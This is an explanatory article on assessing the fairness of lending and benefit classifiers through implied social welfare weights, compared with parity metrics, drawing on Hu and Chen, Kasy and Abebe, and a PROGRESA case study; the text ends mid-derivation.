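# Judging the Fairness of Classifiers by Social Welfare Weights

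## Welfare weights and parity metrics: the background

A social welfare weight measures how much a society values a gain to one person relative to the same gain to another. Economists use these weights to judge taxes, benefits and public projects, which nearly always help some people more than others. Since 2018, a small literature in computer science has applied them to classifiers, which are rules that a computer learns from past data and uses to give each person a positive decision (such as a loan) or a negative one.

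Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide who gets a loan, or a city uses one to decide which households receive rent support. There isn't enough money for every applicant, and someone, perhaps a regulator or an outside auditor, has to judge whether the resulting distribution is fair. Computer scientists have mostly approached that question by comparing rates between groups, such as the bank's approval rates for men and women. A welfare economist would ask how much each loan improves the applicant's life and how much that improvement should count.

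### Utility and the planner

Utility is the economist's measure of how well off a person is. Write uᵢ for the utility of person i and wᵢ for the weight that society puts on it. A common way to express how well the whole society is doing is then

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

Economists call a formula like this, which combines everyone's utility into one number, a social welfare function. Each wᵢ is a utility weight, the amount W rises when person i gains one unit of utility. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, so only the ratios between weights matter. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) scale the weights to add up to one.

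If all n people have the weight 1/n, a unit of utility counts the same whoever receives it. This is the utilitarian view, and economists name the welfare function after Jeremy Bentham. The function named after the philosopher John Rawls is at the other extreme and puts all the weight on the person with the lowest utility. That weight moves to someone else as soon as the worst-off person overtakes them, so Rawlsian weights are not fixed numbers.

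Now imagine a decision-maker who must hand out a limited good so as to make W as large as possible. Economists call this figure the planner. Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, set up the planner's problem for loans. Applicant i's benefit is the change in utility that a loan causes:

Δuᵢ = uᵢ(with the loan) − uᵢ(without it)

Every loan uses up one unit of the budget, so the planner can solve the problem by multiplying each applicant's benefit by that applicant's weight, sorting the products from highest to lowest, and lending down the list until the budget runs out.

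Suppose a lender can make two loans and has four applicants, who would gain benefits of 6, 5, 4 and 1. With equal weights, the lender chooses the first two. If the last two applicants have double weight, the weighted benefits become 6, 5, 8 and 2, and the loans go to the third applicant and the first. The fourth still gets nothing because a loan would benefit them so little. A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence that a lender places a low value on somebody.

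In Hu and Chen's version, the planner's budget equals the number of positive decisions the classifier made. The analysis therefore takes the number of loans as given and assesses only who received them, so a bank that lends far too little to everyone could still get a favorable result.

### Utility weights and dollar weights

Nobody observes utility directly. What an assessor can see is incomes, loan sizes and fees, and so most applied work puts weights on dollars. A dollar weight is the value that society places on one extra dollar in a particular person's hands. Under a social welfare function it is a product:

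dollar weight = utility weight × marginal utility of money

The marginal utility of money is the extra utility a person gets from one more dollar, and it generally falls as income rises. Suppose two people have incomes of $20,000 and $80,000, and an extra dollar gives the poorer one four times as much utility. Three planners might treat them as follows.

| The planner's rule | Utility weights (poorer : richer) | Dollar weights (poorer : richer) |
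|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's utility equally | 1 : 1 | 4 : 1 |
| Count everyone's dollars equally | 1 : 4 | 1 : 1 |
| Count the richer person's utility double | 1 : 2 | 2 : 1 |

In the last row, the dollar weights favour the poorer person, while the utility weights favour the richer one. An assessor who infers a ratio of 2 : 1 from a lender's decisions and takes it for a ratio of utility weights will report that the lender favours the poor. If the ratio is actually one of dollar weights, the lender values a unit of the richer person's wellbeing twice as much as a unit of the poorer person's. Treating every dollar alike, as in the middle row, also favours the richer person in terms of utility, although it sounds neutral.

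Dollar weights and utility weights are easy to confuse because papers name them differently. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, use "utility-weights" for the factors that convert dollars into utility, which are the dollar weights of a planner who counts everyone's utility equally. Their "equity-weights", which express extra concern for the utility of the poor, are utility weights in the sense of W = Σ wᵢuᵢ. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, use dollar weights throughout and call the weights on utility Pareto weights. They also don't require a dollar weight to come from a social welfare function. It may depend on things like family background, if society thinks these affect how deserving a person is.

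Acland and Greenberg give an example in which weighting dollars by income changes whether a policy appears beneficial. The policy brings a corporate attorney $100 and costs a custodial worker $90, so in unweighted dollars society gains $10. If the attorney is at the 90th percentile of American household income and the custodian is at the 25th, their central estimates give a weight of 0.22 to the attorney's dollars and 2.51 to the custodian's. The attorney's gain is then worth $22 and the custodian's loss $226, so the policy does considerable harm.

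### How dollar weights fall with income

Weights like 0.22 and 2.51 come from a formula with one free parameter. The dollar weight is proportional to income raised to a negative power:

dollar weight ∝ income^(−η)

The parameter η (eta) is inequality aversion, the rate at which dollar weights fall as income rises. When income goes up by one per cent, the weight goes down by about η per cent. Since only ratios matter, analysts usually fix the weight at 1 for some reference income, often the median, and write (reference income ÷ income)^η. With a reference income of $40,000:

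| η | Weight at $20,000 | Weight at $80,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 16 |

The power form follows from a standard assumption about utility. Acland and Greenberg start from the function U(y) = (y^(1−ε) − 1)/(1 − ε), which becomes the logarithm of y when ε = 1. Its slope is y^(−ε), so ε (epsilon) measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. They then divide the slope at one income by the slope at the median, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Doubling the function doubles every slope but describes the same preferences and leaves the ratio unchanged.

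η equals ε for a planner who counts everyone's utility equally. More generally, if the planner's utility weights are proportional to income^(−δ), then η = ε + δ. To tell whether a set of dollar weights reflects special concern for the poor, one therefore has to subtract ε from η. Dollar weights with η = 1 favour the poor by 4 to 1 in the table above, but if ε is 1.6, they imply that the planner counts the utility of the person on $80,000 about 2.3 times as heavily as that of the person on $20,000.

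The weights therefore depend heavily on ε, which is an empirical quantity. Acland and Greenberg pooled 1,727 estimates from 158 studies and found a mean of 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.04. That range is fairly narrow for a parameter of this kind, but because ε is an exponent, the weights vary much more. At the 10th percentile of household income, $23,250 in 2021, the weight is 4.2 at the low end of the interval and 11.9 at the high end. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which British officials follow when they appraise public spending, uses 1.3, so £1 to a group with half the median income counts as about £2.46. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting instead assumes 1.0 for the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption, though it lists 1.3 and 1.5 among the plausible values.

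The formula also produces extreme weights at very low and very high incomes. At ε = 2, a dollar to a person on $10,000 counts a hundred times as much as a dollar to a person on $100,000. Acland and Greenberg think this may be about right, since $100 a month could mean a third daily meal for the poorer person and a night out for the richer one. But in a later paper, *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), Acland limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5, partly so that effects on the very poor do not outweigh everything else, and describes the choice of limits as arbitrary.

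Welfare weights assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's, which economists have argued over for about a century. Two people with the same income and tastes may get different amounts of happiness from the same fishing trip, and no instrument could detect the difference. Acland and Greenberg reply that policy analysis compares groups, so it needs only the milder assumption that easily pleased people are equally common across groups. This helps less with a classifier, which decides about individuals. It seems safer to read the weights behind a classifier's decisions as averages over many similar people than as judgments about any one of them.

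### Scores, thresholds and parity metrics

A typical classifier first computes a score for each person from the available data, such as an estimate of the chance that a loan applicant will repay. It then compares the score with a threshold, and only applicants above the threshold get the loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write this rule as Ŷ = 1 if R > t, where R is the score, t the threshold and Ŷ = 1 the positive decision. Let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would in fact repay.

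A parity metric compares some statistic of these decisions across groups. The following counts are invented, for two groups of 100 applicants each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and gets a loan | 48 | 32 |
| Would default, and gets a loan | 12 | 8 |
| All loans | 60 | 40 |

*Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

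The rates in the table are 60 out of 100 and 40 out of 100, so the classifier fails. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy this metric by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that the metric can rule out a perfect forecast. A lender required to make 50 loans in each group would have to refuse ten people in group A who would repay and accept ten in group B who would default, even if it could predict every outcome.

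*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, looks only at the people who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

In group A, 48 of the 60 repayers get a loan, and in group B, 32 of the 40 do. Both shares are 80%, so the metric is satisfied. A real lender would find this hard to check because it seldom learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

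*Predictive parity* turns the condition round and looks only at the people who got a loan:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group B)

In group A, 48 of the 60 borrowers repay, and in group B, 32 of the 40 do. Each share is also 80%, so an approval is equally good evidence of repayment in both groups.

The groups in the table also differ in their false positive rates, the share of people who would default but get a loan. This rate is 30% in group A (12 of 40) and 13% in group B (8 of 60). The false negative rate, the share of people who would repay but are refused a loan, is 20% in both groups. No adjustment can close the gap in false positive rates without changing something else, because the groups have different base rates. In group A, 60% of applicants would repay, compared with 40% in group B.

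Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier with predictive parity cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. When prediction is imperfect and base rates differ, if a score matches the true frequencies within each group, its average must differ between the groups for repayers, defaulters or both.

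Chouldechova's proof rests on one identity. With p for the base rate and PPV for the share of positive decisions that turn out correct,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, and for group B it is 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.13. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the difference in p must make the left-hand side differ too. Not every pair of metrics conflicts. Equal opportunity and predictive parity hold together in the table, and *Fairness Metrics* (2020) confirms that they can do so in general when base rates differ, though the false positive rates are then unequal.

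Both proofs grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its false positive rate was much higher for black defendants, and the company behind it replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both were right. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some such imbalance was unavoidable. (A false positive there is a person whom the score wrongly marks as dangerous. In lending it is a person who gets a loan and defaults, which may or may not be a favour to them.)

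How much the theorems establish about fairness itself is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites Ben Green and Lily Hu's objection that treating a clash of statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". But the theorems do leave an assessor with a choice among metrics, and nothing in the metrics helps to make it. None of the three formulas has a term for what a loan is worth to the person who gets it, so a loan that saves a family business counts the same as one that pays for a second car.

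### Hu and Chen's proposal

Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, computer scientists at Harvard, proposed a way to include that missing quantity. They sketched it in their 2018 workshop paper, with lending as the main application, and developed it in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, which circulated in 2019 and appeared at a conference in 2020. They treat a classifier's decisions as if a planner had made them, and work backwards to the implied weights, which are the weights under which those decisions would have maximised social welfare. They also proved that a stricter parity constraint can leave every group with fewer loans.

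The "as if" matters because a bank that trains a classifier to predict repayment has no view about social welfare, even if its classifier implies one. Hu and Chen accept this. They think the approach fits best in sectors where government has a strong interest in who gets what and can justifiably compare one person's utility with another's, and they include financial services among these. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, go somewhat further. They think nearly every prediction about people allocates something scarce, and that a developer who maximises plain average accuracy has already taken a position on how to distribute it by weighting everyone equally.

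Implied weights on their own settle nothing. If a classifier turns out to count one applicant's utility three times as heavily as another's, the assessor still needs to know whether three is too much. Hu and Chen doubt that any single set of weights deserves to be called the fairest, but they point to three places where economists have looked for defensible ones:

- current policy, from which economists have worked out the weights implicit in, for instance, Norwegian sales taxes and Dutch income taxes
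- philosophical theories of justice, such as those that Matthew Adler, Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet have put into formal terms
- surveys and experiments in which people state or reveal how much redistribution they want

Weights from any of these sources are reference weights. Hu and Chen named the sources in a single paragraph and did not carry out the comparison themselves.

An assessment based on welfare weights follows a fixed order. The assessor first recovers the weights that the classifier's decisions imply, using an estimate of how much a positive decision benefits different people. The assessor then gathers reference weights from theory, policy and surveys, expressed in the same units. Finally, the assessor compares the two sets, considers how the classifier would have to change to bring them closer, and compares the result with the parity metrics.

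## Recovering the weights a classifier implies

Welfare economists usually start from the weights and work out who should get the good. A planner might give more weight to people on low incomes or, as in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), choose weights that secure a minimum level of utility for everyone. Hu and Chen instead work out the weights from the classifier's decisions. Their calculation gives a clear answer when the planner can divide the good into small amounts, but most classifiers only give a yes or a no, which reveals much less about the weights.

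### A good that can be divided

Suppose a city has a fixed sum for rent support and can give each household any amount. Hu and Chen write the planner's problem as

maximise Σ wᵢu(xᵢ, hᵢ), subject to Σ hᵢ ≤ B

Here hᵢ is the amount that household i receives, xᵢ describes everything else about the household, such as its income, and B is the budget. Every household has the same utility function u, so differences in utility come only from x and h. More support always raises utility, but each further dollar raises it by less.

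Let mᵢ be the marginal benefit, meaning the extra utility that household i would get from one more dollar on top of what it already receives. At the best allocation, the product wᵢmᵢ must be the same for every household. If it were 3 for one household and 2 for another, the city could move a dollar from the second to the first and raise social welfare by about 1, so the allocation would not have been the best. Calling the common value k gives

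wᵢmᵢ = k, and therefore wᵢ = k/mᵢ

The constant k is the amount one more dollar of budget would add to social welfare. Because Hu and Chen scale the weights to add up to one, k equals 1 divided by the sum of the 1/mᵢ. Their Proposition 1 states that such weights exist for the decisions of any classifier trained to minimise its errors, and Proposition 2 gives their form as k/mᵢ. The less a household would gain from another dollar, the more its utility must count for the planner to have divided the budget as it did.

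If two households end up with $20,000 and $80,000, and utility is the logarithm of money, their marginal benefits are 1/20,000 and 1/80,000, so the implied weights are 1 to 4. Economists call weights like these Negishi weights and have argued about them in other settings. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that, with logarithmic utility, they weight each person's utility by their lifetime wealth. Its author objects that a good government should count everyone's utility equally, even where it cannot redistribute income. Hu and Chen use such weights only to describe what a classifier does and don't recommend them.

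The equality also has an exception for households that receive nothing. Such a household's product may be lower than k because the planner can't take money away from it, so we can infer only that its weight is at most k/m.

### Yes-or-no decisions

A bank that must accept or refuse each applicant can only make decisions of 1 or 0, with nothing in between. Hu and Chen remark that their proof still holds if one replaces the marginal benefit with the whole benefit of a positive decision, u(xᵢ, 1) − u(xᵢ, 0), but this is true only in a weak sense.

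In the earlier example, a lender has two loans and four applicants, who would gain 6, 5, 4 and 1. The formula k/benefit gives them weights of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.62. Every weighted benefit is then 0.62, so any two loans add 1.24 to social welfare. All six possible pairs of borrowers are therefore optimal, including the pair the lender actually chose, and the planner has no reason to prefer one to another.

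For a yes-or-no classifier, the formula k/benefit doesn't depend on the decisions. With a divisible good, the marginal benefit depends on how much someone already receives, so a different allocation leads to different weights. But the benefit of a loan is the difference between having it and not having it, which is the same whether or not the bank approves it. A lender that picks the first two applicants would therefore get the same weights as one that picks the last two. An assessor who reports these weights is reporting only the reciprocals of the benefit estimates, multiplied by a constant.

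To learn something from the decisions, the assessor has to ask for weights that make them strictly better than the alternatives. For every applicant i whom the lender accepts and every applicant j whom it refuses, this requires

wᵢ × benefitᵢ > wⱼ × benefitⱼ

or, rearranged,

wᵢ/wⱼ > benefitⱼ/benefitᵢ

Suppose the lender picks the first and third applicants. The third gains 4 and the second would have gained 5, so the third applicant's weight must be more than 1.25 times the second's. The other three comparisons give lower bounds of 5/6, 1/4 and 1/6, from which we learn little because equal weights satisfy them all. The bound of 1.25 rules out equal weights but sets no upper limit, so the third applicant's utility might count 1.3 times as much as the second's, or a hundred times. There is no bound between the first and third applicants' weights, because the lender accepted both.

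### Weights from scores

In their 2018 workshop paper, Hu and Chen get more out of a classifier by using its scores. (Their score is an applicant's distance from the boundary that separates acceptances from refusals.) They require the planner to rank all the applicants in the same order as the classifier, and to be indifferent between two applicants with the same score. The weighted benefit must then depend on the score alone and rise with it:

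weight × benefit = k × f(score), and therefore weight = f(score) × k/benefit

where f is any increasing function with positive values.

In the proof, the planner again lends to applicants in descending order of weighted benefit until the budget runs out. The scores give the same order, and the budget equals the number of loans the classifier approved, so the planner approves the same applicants as the classifier.

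Matching the whole ranking is a stricter requirement than matching the decisions. One way to justify it is to require that the same weights work however many loans the bank can afford. If the bank could afford one fewer loan, it would drop the approved borrower with the lowest score, and the planner would have to make the same choice.

In return, the assessor can compare the weights of any two applicants, including two whom the bank accepted. If their scores are equal, the ratio of their weights is exactly the inverse of the ratio of their benefits. If their scores differ, the assessor again gets only a bound, because the classifier does not determine f. The next table uses invented scores for the four applicants, a threshold of 0.7, and k = 1.

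| Applicant | Benefit | Score | Loan | Weight if f is the score | Weight if f is the score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0.9 | yes | 0.150 | 0.135 |
| Second | 5 | 0.6 | no | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| Third | 4 | 0.8 | yes | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.3 | no | 0.300 | 0.090 |

The fourth applicant has the highest weight in one column and a lower weight than either borrower in the other, yet both sets of weights reproduce the classifier's ranking perfectly. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of any single list of implied weights for a yes-or-no classifier, and ask what was used to produce it besides the classifier.

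Hu and Chen point out that k/benefit and f can both be higher for richer applicants, and that the two effects multiply. When an extra dollar is worth less to richer people, a loan benefits them less, so k/benefit is higher for them. Richer applicants also tend to have higher credit scores, which raises f. If the benefit of a loan doesn't depend on income, k/benefit is the same for everyone and the weights depend only on the score.

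The version of *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that Hu and Chen published in 2020 puts the k/m weights in an appendix, summarizes them briefly in the discussion, and omits the weights from scores. The main text is about the effect of fairness constraints, and for that purpose it assumes that everyone gains equally from a positive decision. With equal gains, the bounds imply only that anybody the classifier accepts counts for more than anybody it refuses, so the method is of little use until someone estimates how benefits differ.

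### Two loan applicants

Suppose a bank can make one more loan. Two people apply, one with resources of $160,000 and the other with $20,000, and the loan would be worth $5,000 to either of them after repayment. The bank's classifier picks the richer applicant. With logarithmic utility, the benefits are

richer applicant: ln(165,000) − ln(160,000) = 0.031

poorer applicant: ln(25,000) − ln(20,000) = 0.223

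The loan would do the poorer applicant 7.25 times as much good (before rounding), so the decision is optimal only if the richer applicant's utility counts at least 7.25 times as much. The same decision looks much milder in dollars. Both applicants would gain $5,000, so a dollar to the richer one must count at least 1 times as much as a dollar to the poorer one.

The classifier presumably had a reason for its choice. Say that the poorer applicant has a 40% chance of defaulting, and that a default would cost them $5,000 and leave them with $15,000. Their expected benefit is now

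0.6 × ln(25/20) + 0.4 × ln(15/20) = 0.134 − 0.115 = 0.019

This is less than the richer applicant's 0.031, and the bound falls from 7.25 to 0.61. Equal weights now justify the decision, as would weights that favour the poorer applicant by up to about 1.6 to 1.

The classifier and its decision are the same in both versions of the example, which differ only in what they assume happens to a borrower who can't repay. In one version the bank seems to care far more about the rich, and in the other it does what a utilitarian would do.

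Bounds become more useful when there are many applicants and the assessor gives everyone in an income group the same weight. In the case without defaults, the ratio of the richer group's weight to the poorer group's is at least 7.25. Suppose the bank also lends to another applicant with $20,000, who gains 0.223, and refuses one with $160,000, who would have received $2,500 from the loan and gained 0.0155. The poorer group's weight times 0.223 must then be at least the richer group's weight times 0.0155, so the ratio is at most 14.4 and lies between 7.25 and 14.4. If the refused loan had been worth $10,000, the upper limit would have been 3.7, which is below the lower limit of 7.25, and no single pair of group weights could have justified the bank's decisions.

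### What counts as a benefit

Much depends on how the benefit is measured. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tell auditors to choose the measure before they begin any analysis, and mention income, education and jail time as candidates. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, gives a longer list that runs from legal rights to what people actually achieve, judged by their own preferences. He also asks whose welfare to count, since a decision about one person can affect children, neighbours or future generations. Preferences can be hard to guess. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) points out that people sometimes don't want an algorithm to be perfectly accurate, since someone who expects to default may still want the loan.

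In lending, two reasonable measures of benefit can lead to opposite conclusions. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, measure the effect of a loan by the expected change in the borrower's credit score:

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

The function ρ(x) is the chance that a borrower with score x repays, c₊ is the rise in the score after repayment, and c₋ is the (negative) change after a default. If repaying added 60 points and defaulting took away 120, a borrower would need better than a two-in-three chance of repaying for their score to rise on average.

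On this measure, the applicants with the highest scores benefit most. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any given share of a group that gets loans, lending to everyone above a threshold produces the largest average improvement in that group. Equal weights therefore justify the bank's usual practice, at least within a group. If benefit is instead measured by the utility of extra income, poorer people benefit more, and the same threshold implies that the bank favours the rich. Neither measure seems adequate alone. A credit score is a poor stand-in for how well someone's life is going, and the income measure leaves out default, as if loans never had to be repaid.

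*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) avoids part of the difficulty by looking only at qualified applicants. It argues that wrongly refusing a poor applicant does more harm than wrongly refusing a rich one, because money is worth more to the poor. If the poorer applicant in the example would have repaid, the bound of 7.25 stands. But nobody knows at the time of the decision which applicants are qualified.

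Another problem is that the chance of default usually comes from the bank itself. Liu and colleagues consider a bank that underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays. Suppose the poorer applicant's true chance of default is 20% but the bank believes it is 40%. The bound is 3.9 with the true figure and 0.61 with the bank's. An assessor who uses the bank's predictions will clear the bank because of its mistake. Using those predictions may be right for finding out what the bank was trying to do, but it's wrong for finding out what its decisions do to people.

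A refusal also affects the applicant, but Liu and colleagues set this effect to zero in their main model. They show that the assumption can be dropped by subtracting the average effect of a refusal from the average effect of a loan. Doing so could considerably change the comparison between rich and poor. The applicant with $160,000 can probably borrow elsewhere at a slightly higher rate, so a refusal costs them little, while the applicant with $20,000 may have no other lender.

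Hu and Chen's Proposition 1 assumes that every marginal benefit is greater than zero, so it does not cover positive decisions that harm the people who receive them. If a bank lends to someone whom the loan will hurt on average and refuses someone whom it would help, the condition for an optimal decision has a negative number on the left and a positive number on the right, so no positive weights can satisfy it. The planner interpretation then fails, and the assessor can report only that the decision was bad for the borrower and that the bank had a better one available.

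### The curvature of utility and the budget

The logarithm is one choice of utility function, the power form with ε = 1. The smallest richer-to-poorer ratio of utility weights that justifies the bank's decision varies with ε as follows.

| ε | Both certain to repay | Poorer applicant has a 40% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 7.25 | 0.61 |
| 1.3 | 13.1 | 0.57 |
| 1.6 | 23.9 | about 0 |
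| 2 | 52.8 | below 0 |

In the middle column, more curvature always makes the bank look more biased towards the rich, but the values in the last column rise and then fall. Greater curvature makes a $5,000 gain more valuable to the poorer applicant relative to the richer one, but it increases the harm of a $5,000 loss even more. By ε = 1.6 the loss outweighs the gain, so refusing the loan benefits the poorer applicant. An assessor who chooses a high ε to favour the poor can therefore end up excusing a lender that refuses them loans.

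The evidence doesn't settle which row is right. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, acknowledge considerable uncertainty about ε despite many attempts to estimate it. Hammitt (2026) is more sceptical. He thinks that every method of estimating how the value of money varies with income needs strong assumptions, which people don't always recognise, and that analysts must therefore choose weights by judgment. If he is right, implied weights on utility depend partly on the assessor's own judgment, and it is sensible to report them for several values of ε.

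The bound also depends on how much of the budget each loan uses. Hu and Chen's proof of the 2018 theorem assumes that every positive decision costs the same, but real loans differ in size. If the richer applicant's loan tied up twice as much of the bank's money, the bank could have made two loans to people like the poorer applicant, and in the case without defaults the bound would double to 14.5.

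The planner in these calculations also ignores the bank's profits, although a lender that loses money on every default will soon stop lending. Kasy mentions a compromise that gives the decision-maker's profits their own weight in social welfare. If lending to the richer applicant earns the bank more, the profit then justifies part of the decision, and the bound on the applicants' weights falls. How far it falls depends on how much the assessor thinks a dollar of profit is worth to society, so the assessor needs a reference weight for profit too.

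### Whose interests an algorithm serves

Kasy and Abebe use the same inversion for a different purpose. They think that the usual debate about fairness leaves out who gets to choose an algorithm's objective. To study this, they propose using implied weights, which they also call inverse welfare weights. These are the weights one would have to place on different people's welfare to find the algorithm's decisions optimal. They offer them as one measure of those people's effective social power.

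Their result replaces the fixed budget with a cost c for each positive decision. Write ω for the weight on a person's outcome and "benefit" for the average effect of a positive decision on people with the same observable features. Kasy and Abebe show that an algorithm's decisions are optimal if and only if

- ω > c/benefit for people whom it always accepts
- ω < c/benefit for people whom it always refuses
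- ω = c/benefit for people whom it accepts at random, with some probability between 0 and 1

For yes-or-no rules these are the bounds from before, with c in the place of k. A known cost adds something, though. Suppose a training programme costs $2,000 a place. If it refuses someone whose income would have risen by $5,000, a dollar to that person counts for less than 0.4 of a dollar of the programme's money. If it accepts someone who gains only $1,000, a dollar to that person counts for more than 2. With a fixed budget, the assessor learns only how applicants compare with each other. With a cost, a programme or a bank that is too stingy with everybody shows up as one that places a low weight on everybody it refuses. (The outcome here is income, so these are dollar weights.)

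It is less clear whether such weights measure power. Kasy and Abebe separate a person's outcome from what they call merit, which is what the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity or a borrower's repayment. Take an employer who hires everyone whose predicted productivity is higher than the wage. Dividing each worker's predicted productivity by their own benefit from the job gives one set of weights that always reproduces this rule. Workers therefore have high weights if they are worth a lot to the employer compared with what they gain from the job. The algorithm serves their interests as a side effect of their usefulness to the employer, which seems different from their having power over it. If the employer's needs changed, their weights would fall and they could do nothing about it.

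The implied weights cover only the people about whom the algorithm decides, so they leave out its owner, the party with the most obvious power. Kasy's later work puts more emphasis on the owner. Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction* under the same title, agrees with him that "decision weights are tilted" towards those who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs. To capture this tilt with implied weights, one would have to include profits in the social welfare function and solve for their weight too. Alternatively, one could keep profits separate from social welfare. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, give the policymaker a social welfare function and the algorithm's designer a private objective. On that approach, implied weights are best read as the weights a policymaker would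 have to hold to endorse decisions that somebody else made for private reasons.

Kasy and Abebe's condition for random decisions is the only one of the three that gives an exact weight. A school that holds a lottery among similar applicants reveals how it values them, provided one knows the benefit of a place. The formula only works if the decisions are really random. Suppose an auditor sorts a bank's applicants into income brackets and finds that the bank accepts 70% of the richest bracket and 30% of the poorest. The exact formula doesn't apply to these brackets, even though both rates lie between 0 and 1, because the bank chose applicants within each bracket using information the auditor doesn't have, rather than at random. The formula would also give the same weights if the two rates were swapped.

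Randomness also helps in estimating the benefits. Kasy notes that if a classifier always refuses people with certain features, data from its decisions can't show what a loan would have done for them. Most classifiers in use work this way. An assessor who wants to estimate both the benefits and the weights therefore needs an experiment, a lottery or additional assumptions.

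## Estimating implied weights when benefits differ between people

Mexico's government ran an experiment of this kind in the late 1990s. It randomly chose which villages would be first to join PROGRESA, a programme that paid cash to poor families if they kept up school attendance and visits to the doctor. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) used the results to estimate how much different households gained. They then worked out which weights would justify the programme's ranking of those households.

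PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above others. These households may have gained more from the money, or their welfare may have had a higher weight in the ranking. We can't tell which from the ranking alone, because the same ranking fits several sets of weights. Suppose a ranking puts poor households at the top. If everyone gains equally, it fits higher weights for the poor. If the poor gain more, it also fits equal weights. If the poor gain much more, it even fits higher weights for the rich, as long as those weights don't cancel the difference in gains.

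### The model

Björkegren and colleagues assume that the policy ranks household i by the following quantity plus a random error:

ΔSᵢ = wᵢ × (b₁Δvᵢ₁ + b₂Δvᵢ₂ + b₃Δvᵢ₃ + a)

Here wᵢ is the household's utility weight, each Δv is the programme's effect on one outcome, and each b is the value of that outcome implied by the ranking. The outcomes are consumption per person (in logarithms), days young children were sick, and days older children missed school. The constant a is the value of giving a household the money, regardless of what happens to the three outcomes. The term in brackets is the household's benefit, so the expression is still weight times benefit. Hu and Chen took the benefit function as known, but here the analyst estimates part of it along with the weights.

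The weight depends on five traits: the household's log income, its size, the age of its head, whether the head is indigenous, and whether the head finished middle school. The logarithm of the weight is the sum of these traits, each multiplied by a coefficient. For instance, a coefficient of 0.1 on household size means each extra member raises the weight by about 10%.

### Measuring the gains

The evaluation of PROGRESA covered 506 villages. Officials randomly assigned 320 of them to join in the summer of 1998, and the other 186 had to wait until 2000, so any systematic difference between the two groups in November 1999 was an effect of the programme. Björkegren and colleagues study the ranking of 7,767 households that had at least one child aged five or under and one aged 6 to 16. They estimate the programme's effects from 6,784 households that were eligible for the transfer or would have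 been once their village joined.

Their main estimates come from a linear regression that lets the effect vary with a household's traits. As a check, they replace the regression with a causal forest, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed to find out who gains most from a treatment. A causal forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree takes a random part of the data and repeatedly splits the households in two, for example by income or by the age of the household head, choosing the splits that make the treatment effect differ most between the two sides. Each final group contains similar households, and its estimated effect is the average outcome of its treated members minus that of its untreated members. The tree uses some households to choose the splits and others to measure the effects, which reduces the risk of mistaking a chance pattern for a real difference. The forest then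 combines the trees to predict the effect for each household. The tutorial chapter *Policy Learning I* points out that no separate test sample is necessary, because the forest can predict the effect for a household in the data from only the trees built without it.

On average, PROGRESA raised consumption by about 16%, reduced sickness by 0.165 days per young child, and had almost no effect on school attendance. The effect on consumption varied widely, from a slight fall in some households to a rise of nearly 50% in others. Indigenous and lower-income households tended to gain more.

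### Fitting the ranking

The second step finds the weights and values that make the actual ranking as probable as possible. Imagine the policy filling its list from the top. It picks the first household from all 7,767, removes it, picks the second from those that remain, and carries on to the end. If the random errors follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the probability that household i comes next is

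Lᵢ = exp(ΔSᵢ) / Σ exp(ΔSₖ)

where the sum runs over household i and every household ranked below it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole ranking.

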